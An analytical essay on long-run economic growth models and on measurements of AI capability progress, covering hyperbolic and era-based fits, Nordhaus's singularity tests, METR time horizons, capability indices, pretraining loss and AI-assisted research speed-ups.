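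World output, like population, stopped growing hyperbolically when people began to have fewer children and grow richer. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, argues that both grew hyperbolically for two million years and began to slow only around 1950. He plots 1/output against time, which turns a hyperbola into a falling straight line, and argues that a straight line rules out a separate industrial take-off. But the curve he fitted to world output reaches infinity in 1979. His plot makes the poor fit to recent output hard to see, because recent output is so large that its reciprocal is close to zero, while the least reliable ancient figures take up most of the chart.

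The economist Robin Hanson thought a hyperbola was the wrong shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, described two million years of world output as a series of exponential eras. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years once farming dominated, from about 4900 BCE. Industry is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. He combined each pair of eras with the formula

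C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the old way of living and y that of the new. If a is 1, the two simply add up. A larger a makes the switch more sudden and a smaller one makes it more gradual. Hanson's fit gave 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land, and 0.094 for industry, which he thinks complemented farming. Industry's transition is so gradual that he put its midpoint in 2020.

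By his measure, the average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the model based on eras because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three.

Hanson then asked when another era might begin. Each era had grown more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, so the next might double output every one to three weeks. Hanson gives the doubling time in days in the abstract of a later version. The evidence for such numbers is very thin, since there have been only two transitions between human eras, and he adds a third data point from the growth of animal brains. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had already passed by 2000.

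David Roodman returned to the hyperbola but added chance. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes world output y roughly as

growth rate of y = s · y^B + δ + random shock

The term s · y^B is the feedback from the size of the economy, and δ is a constant rate of gain or decay. If B is above zero, growth tends to speed up and output can reach infinity. Each shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so an epidemic might delay that growth by centuries.

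Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE, so doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. The probability of growth without an eventual explosion was about one in 10⁶⁹.

When he ran the same kind of model with a starting date of a million years ago, humanity had only about a 2% chance of ever reaching economic takeoff. He also fitted the model to income per person alone, and in the typical simulation income exploded by 6600 BCE. So the formula works for total output over one period but fails badly on closely related data.

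### How the forecasts did

The best test is how well a model predicts the period after its data ended. Roodman also fitted his model to data that stopped in 2000. The table uses a simple hyperbola with the exponent and end date from that fit, and the constants in Hanson's May 2000 version. The third row extends the average growth rate from 1950 to 2000, just under 4% a year.

| Forecast from 2000 | Rise in world output by 2019 |
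|---|---|
| Roodman's hyperbola | 4.9-fold |
| Hanson's eras | 2.7-fold |
| Constant growth at the 1950–2000 rate | 2.1-fold |
| Actual | 2-fold |

Both theories of acceleration did worse than a constant growth rate. Hanson's gradual transition to industry came closer than the hyperbola, but it too required the growth rate to keep rising, to about 5.5% a year by 2020.

In Roodman's fit to data up to 2000, the median predicted date of the explosion was 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, 28 years away, so the predicted explosion was only three years closer after 19 years. Growth since 2019 has also been slower than the later forecast implies. On a hyperbola ending in 2047, world output would have risen about 55% between 2019 and 2025. It rose by roughly a fifth, over a period that includes the pandemic year.

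Roodman reports much of this weakness himself. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. Output was unexpectedly high during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and unexpectedly low from 1960 onwards. Independent shocks should not come in such long runs, so something the model leaves out must have changed the pace of growth. Random shocks could still return the economy to the old curve, but the model does not explain why it left.

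His defence is that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. If technology, capital and population all depend on output, a standard growth model almost never settles at a constant positive rate. Economists get a constant rate by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Population is the natural candidate, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at about 1.7% a year.

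Part of the answer may be that the research workforce grew much faster than the population, as it did in Bloom and colleagues' data. That can't continue forever, because researchers can't outnumber the whole workforce. This limit is at least as much a reason to expect slower growth as to expect a return to the hyperbola.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would need infinite energy. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, the economy approached the explosion and then collapsed to nothing. He takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

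### What the ancient figures are worth

All these fits depend on ancient population figures that come largely from one source, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Kremer used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900. DeLong (1998) built a history of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used DeLong's series. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman uses, relied on the same atlas for much of the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). The studies' agreement about the distant past is therefore not independent confirmation.

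The income figures are even weaker. Roodman assumes that everyone before 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year. Between the few later dates for which Maddison has estimates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. World income per person in his data therefore drops slightly after the Black Death, although historians think European survivors became richer.

DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, using a relationship he found in data from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When his figures replace Roodman's and the data stop in 2000, the median projected date of the explosion moves from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed.

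Population estimates can also contain arithmetic errors. Hanson's figure for the world population about 750,000 years ago, half a million, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied Weiss's own figures for inhabited area and population density and got 9.65 million.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that such data cannot support a hyperbola. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Of the archaeological datasets he examined, the better-grounded ones were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains the increase at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

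A simple calculation shows that a small error in the population figures can hide or create an acceleration. The standard figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The second row of the table raises only the figure for the year 1, by 50%.

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
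| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

Growth sped up after the year 1 if the standard figure for that year is used, but slowed down if a higher one is. A widely used historical database puts the uncertainty for that year at 75% in either direction, so the data are consistent with both.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the first fifteen centuries CE are too noisy to show acceleration. But he pointed out that dropping them also removes some of the main evidence against a smooth curve, because growth in that period was lower than a hyperbola requires. He added that three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one random hyperbola and fit the more reliable data after 1500 badly. In Kremer's table, population growth looks more like a climb than a step, rising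 from about 0.25% a year in the early sixteenth century to 0.45% in the late eighteenth and 0.8% by 1900.

Kremer answered the charge that compilers built the hyperbola into their estimates. He argued that McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population jumping after great inventions and then levelling off, so any bias in their figures should have worked against his result. Roodman also checked for errors that grow with age. He scaled the oldest figures down to about a third, with smaller cuts for later ones, and then did the reverse. The median explosion date moved only between 2050 and 2043. This test covers errors that all go in one direction, but not a mistake at a single date, like the one in the table above.

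Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the whole period, but the fit is most ambiguous before 1500, where the rival theories differ most. As with the six information-technology records, the data make it much clearer that growth sped up than whether it did so smoothly or in jumps.

The choice between a hyperbola and a series of eras still matters for forecasting. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that a series of eras suggests slower growth than a hyperbola until the next era begins, and possibly much faster growth afterwards. A series of eras does not guarantee steady growth. If each era were a hundred times as fast as the last and produced a similar number of doublings, infinitely many eras would fit into a finite time,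 like Modis's shrinking gaps between milestones.

### Signs of an economic singularity

Nordhaus avoided the ancient data by asking what a modern economy would look like as runaway growth approached. His 2021 journal article *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* models an economy in which computers and software can increasingly replace workers. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of the simulations. The number of workers is constant, and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. The elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25, so when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use 1.25% more capital per worker.

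An elasticity above 1 is what allows growth to take off. As capital becomes more productive, firms replace so much labour that capital's share of total income rises. If the capital stock grows as fast as output, then approximately

growth of output = 10% × share / (1 − share)

where the share is capital's share of income. Growth is 4.3% a year when the share is 30%, 10% when it is half and 40% when it is 80%. Growth speeds up although the pace of innovation never changes. With an elasticity below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck instead and capital's share shrinks.

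A forum summary of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, goes through six signs that Nordhaus looked for in American data.

| What an approaching singularity requires | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed: it slowed |
| Wage growth speeds up | Failed: it slowed |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | Failed: outside computing, they fell slowly |
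| The capital stock grows relative to output | Failed: it shrank slightly |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Passed, but the rise was slow |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Passed, but the rise was slow |

Futurism reports that only two of seven signs of a singularity were present. Extrapolating those two puts a singularity at least a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

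The passed tests are weak evidence for a singularity, because capital's share of income can rise for other reasons, such as higher profits in industries with little competition. But the failed tests also depend on the model, because the prices of ordinary machines and buildings need not fall quickly if growth comes from software.

Later figures on growth have not changed the result. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that American output has grown by more than 3.5% in only two years this century: 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the pandemic recovery. Kurzweil himself acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in *The Singularity is Nearer*. The February 2026 study by Jones and colleagues still favoured productivity growth of a constant amount each year over growth of a constant percentage, so Nordhaus's most direct test still fails.

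But these tests would give little warning. In the same discussion, Christiano described an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two while the rest grows normally. If such a sector doubles every year and makes up 0.1% of the economy, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to notice in national statistics. Seven years later it makes up about a tenth of the economy and adds about ten points. Slow growth in productivity and wages today is therefore good evidence against a singularity in the next few years, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

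## AI capabilities since 2019

An AI-driven take-off may appear in national statistics only after a delay, so the newest claims of acceleration rest on measurements of AI models. These measurements cover seven years at most, and the most striking claim depends only on data from 2026.

### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled programmers to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Longer tasks are harder for the models, so METR fits an S-curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of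 Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, so the original finding was fast growth without acceleration. METR noted that the pace might have risen in 2024, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this.

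Ordinary search could produce such a curve. Suppose a model makes fatal errors at a rate of h per hour of human working time, so that it completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−ht). Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then 0.69/h. If developers cut h by a third with each new model, the horizon grows by half each time, and regular releases make it grow exponentially. Developers can speed up this growth by releasing models more often or removing a larger share of errors each time, and extra staff and computing power help with both.

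### Start dates, task sets and a ceiling

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contains new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times in days. The last column uses the new rates to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Anthropic released that model in November 2025.

| Models included | Old set, 170 tasks | New set, 228 tasks | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
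|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 122 hours |

Estimates with later start dates show faster growth but are based on fewer models. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, and the first row relies on old results for the three earliest. The 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 days for the new ones.

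The choice of tasks can change the measured rate of progress. With METR's new tasks, the horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5, from August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time calculated from these two models fell from about 159 days to 109, though neither model had changed. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If its estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, the horizons of recent models would be overstated by up to a factor of two.

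Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a week after METR published these rates, so the model provides a small test of them. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at the three rates in the new set gives horizons of about 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, but the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes all three projections.

The result still surprised forecasters. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but it was halfway there by February (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

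*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update that METR published in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. Fast growth on tasks that a computer can check may therefore exaggerate progress in research, where much of the work is choosing the right question.

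### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most AI benchmarks are informative for only a short time. Models that are slightly too weak and models that are far too weak both score 0%, and a few years later every new model scores near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking many benchmarks statistically. The results of models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one show how much the tests differ in difficulty, which lets the analyst place models that took only one of them on a common scale.

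The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also built one for mathematics, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Like Elo ratings, the index is logarithmic, so the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially when the index rises in a straight line, and faster than exponentially when it bends upward.

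Epoch AI found that the best models' yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nearly doubled in 2024. In April 2026 it tested this finding by fitting eight curves to past data and scoring their predictions for the following six months. It used the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and an index based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML. Curves that included an acceleration predicted best on the first three. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, though only about a year of the WeirdML data predates the suspected change.

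Epoch predicted the three accelerating measures best with two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate.

In 2024 developers began to use far more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers, and that change alone would explain the two lines. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which dominate the three accelerating measures. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the speed-up could be a one-time effect. Spending on reinforcement learning started very low, so it could grow unusually fast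 until it caught up with spending on the rest of training. The horizon would then end up less than a year ahead of its old trend.

Breakpoints are also easy to find in short series, since a random walk with drift would produce some by chance. Anthropic's own version of the index shows how much the date of the break matters. Before the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company's models had gained about 15 points a year. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth then rose 1.9-fold, but with a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose 4.3-fold. Outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of the public index, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

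### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed tracking progress without benchmarks, by measuring how well language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Models learn to do this from a huge collection of text during pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

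OpenAI tested 13 models on code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because they imply that each tenfold increase in computing power removes a similar percentage of the avoidable loss, and therefore a smaller absolute amount each time.

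Much of the factor of seven comes from how slow the earlier period was. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4 came out in March 2023, at most a year after GPT-3.5, so the loss was falling by at least 0.08 a year, at least half the 2026 pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A line from 2022 to 2026 therefore averages the early fall with a long period of little change.

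That pattern suggests a backlog. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a large increase in computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, progress should slow once the backlog is used up. This cannot be tested yet because the published losses include less than a year of fast progress.

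Measurement could account for some of the change too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. This affects loss per token, and Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for it. But OpenAI made that change in 2024, so it would not explain a bend in 2026. The set of test code was also small.

The more serious problem is that loss and the capability indices accelerated at different times. The ECI sped up in 2024, when the loss was flat, and did not speed up again when the loss fell in 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in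 how well they use extra tokens when answering.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress does not show up as lower loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is a poor measure of how much overall progress has sped up.

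Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has similar doubts. Pachocki had suggested that companies use the loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and called the measure an excellent research tool. But he argued that it leaves out reinforcement learning, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting the loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

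### More effort or real feedback

Research effort has grown enough to explain a good deal of acceleration. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand two years later. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. In Jones's growth equation, a fourfold increase in effort doubles the pace of progress if λ is 0.5 and ideas don't get harder to find, which is about the acceleration seen in the ECI.

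Kaplan reports that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in AI capabilities than larger training runs have. He also reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders usually assume. But researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still regards it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

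Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need a sixth of the computation they needed a year earlier to reach the same capability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and the data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model design. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

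The two studies cover different kinds of training, but scale may explain part of the gap. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. A company that adopts it while its training runs are growing will record a large algorithmic gain, although that gain depends on the extra computing power. If computing power stopped growing, some of the apparent algorithmic progress would stop too.

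The case for feedback is that AI now does part of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The share of work Claude does is different from how much it speeds up the company. If Claude did 26% of a fixed list of tasks instantly, and the researchers moved to the other 74%, the company would finish the list about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain could be larger if Claude also helped with the remaining tasks, or smaller if it mostly did work that nobody would otherwise have done. Experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

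Other estimates are higher. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses this figure to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR assessed the overall pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

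Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published scores and found that they also fit well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.6 times the old rate.

The timing also casts doubt on feedback from AI as the cause of faster progress. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of improvement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about doubled once each, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. The forum commenter Popst adds that the 2024 speed-up came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much. Feedback from AI therefore cannot explain OpenAI's speed-up. If large-scale reinforcement learning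 caused it, the simplest explanation for Anthropic's is that the company adopted the same technique later. This doesn't rule out feedback in 2026, when AI tools were far better, but a doubling in the rate of improvement is not evidence of feedback on its own.

### Data that would show feedback

Companies could settle much of this by publishing each quarter how efficient their algorithms are at fixed scales of computing power and how much research effort went into them. One could then apply the effort-axis test described for component search. Raschka has asked for something similar, a plot of loss against training computation.

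The effort axis should include human hours and computing power spent on experiments, but not work done by AI. AI's work is the feedback being measured, so counting it as effort would hide its effect. If the improvement per doubling of effort rises with Claude's share of the work, AI has probably made each unit of human effort more productive.

A new technique could also raise it, as reinforcement learning may have done in 2024, so an experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign research teams with the same staff and computing budget to use either its newest model or one six months older. The difference in their progress would measure how much the newer model speeds up research. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each percentage gain would also have to lead to another at least as large, as in Nordhaus's condition for costs and production.

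Running costs also need checking, since a model may complete longer tasks only because its users pay for more computation each time. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing how fast running costs and time horizons double. If costs double faster, each hour of horizon is becoming more expensive, and some of the progress comes from higher spending.

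### The jolting hypothesis

Some researchers look for acceleration in the shape of the curve alone. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes that AI capability, C, grows superexponentially, and defines this as a positive third derivative:

C‴(t) > 0

The first derivative is the speed of improvement and the second is its acceleration. The third, which Orban calls the jolt, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban's definition counts growth as superexponential if the jolt is positive. An ordinary exponential, C = e^(kt), meets this definition whenever k is positive, because its third derivative is k³ · e^(kt). The cubic C = t³ also meets it, with a third derivative of 6, although its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The definition therefore includes constant and even slowing percentage growth. Orban concedes that a positive jolt does not ensure shrinking doubling times.

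Another of his formulas comes closer to what he needs:

J = (C‴ · C) / (C′ · C″)

J is 1 for any growing exponential, 1/3 for t³, and 3 for the hyperbola 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches T. A threshold of 1 would separate these cases, but Orban's test for a jolt checks only whether the third derivative is positive. A simpler test would be to check whether the logarithm of C curves upward.

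Orban had no suitable data on real AI systems, so he tested a jolt detector on simulated curves. It found 95% of the jolts when there was little noise and 85% when there was a lot, with false alarms on 5% and 15% of the curves without jolts. The test shows that the detector can recognize the patterns he programmed, but it is not evidence that AI progress follows them. Real data would be harder to use, because detecting a jolt means estimating a third derivative, which magnifies noise. If observations are equally spaced and their errors are independent, an estimate from four neighbouring points has about 4.5 times the error of a single point.

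### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on a superexponential curve. In one version of the forecast behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next three take 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast, objecting that there was little evidence for this curve and that it largely determined the result whatever the starting data. The arithmetic supports the second objection. The curve takes 31 months to go from a horizon of one hour to 20,000 hours, about ten years of human work, and 37 months if it starts from one second. Starting 3,600 times lower therefore adds only six months, whereas with a constant doubling time of four months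 it would add almost four years.

The authors conceded several points and revised their model, but still expected doubling times to shrink. An AI that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches. They also expected later doublings to be easier, because a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one. This argument supports an eventual speed-up, but not its timing or the figure of 10% per doubling.

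Later measurements partly support both sides. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and shows the predicted horizon of the best model just over eleven months later.

| Rule | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 7 hours |
| First doubling in four months, each later one 10% shorter | 9 hours |
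| Measured, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The prediction that the old seven-month doubling trend would prove too slow was correct, although the starting figure is uncertain by a factor of almost two. But the measurement is also consistent with a constant four-month doubling time, so titotal is still right that the data do not favour shrinking doubling times over a single lasting change of pace.

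By autumn the curve in *AI 2027* was probably too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. The curve was more than 110 times too high for both. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41, so most of the gap comes from the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and messy real work. Against the benchmark estimates alone, the curve was about three times too high, which at recent doubling times puts the models roughly four to eight months behind it.

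The *AI 2027* scenario did better on the speed of research. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote it, calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Horizons grew more slowly than in the scenario, but research apparently sped up sooner, so the link their models assumed between the two does not seem to hold.

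Their forecasts have also changed a lot. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November all of them expected it in 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.
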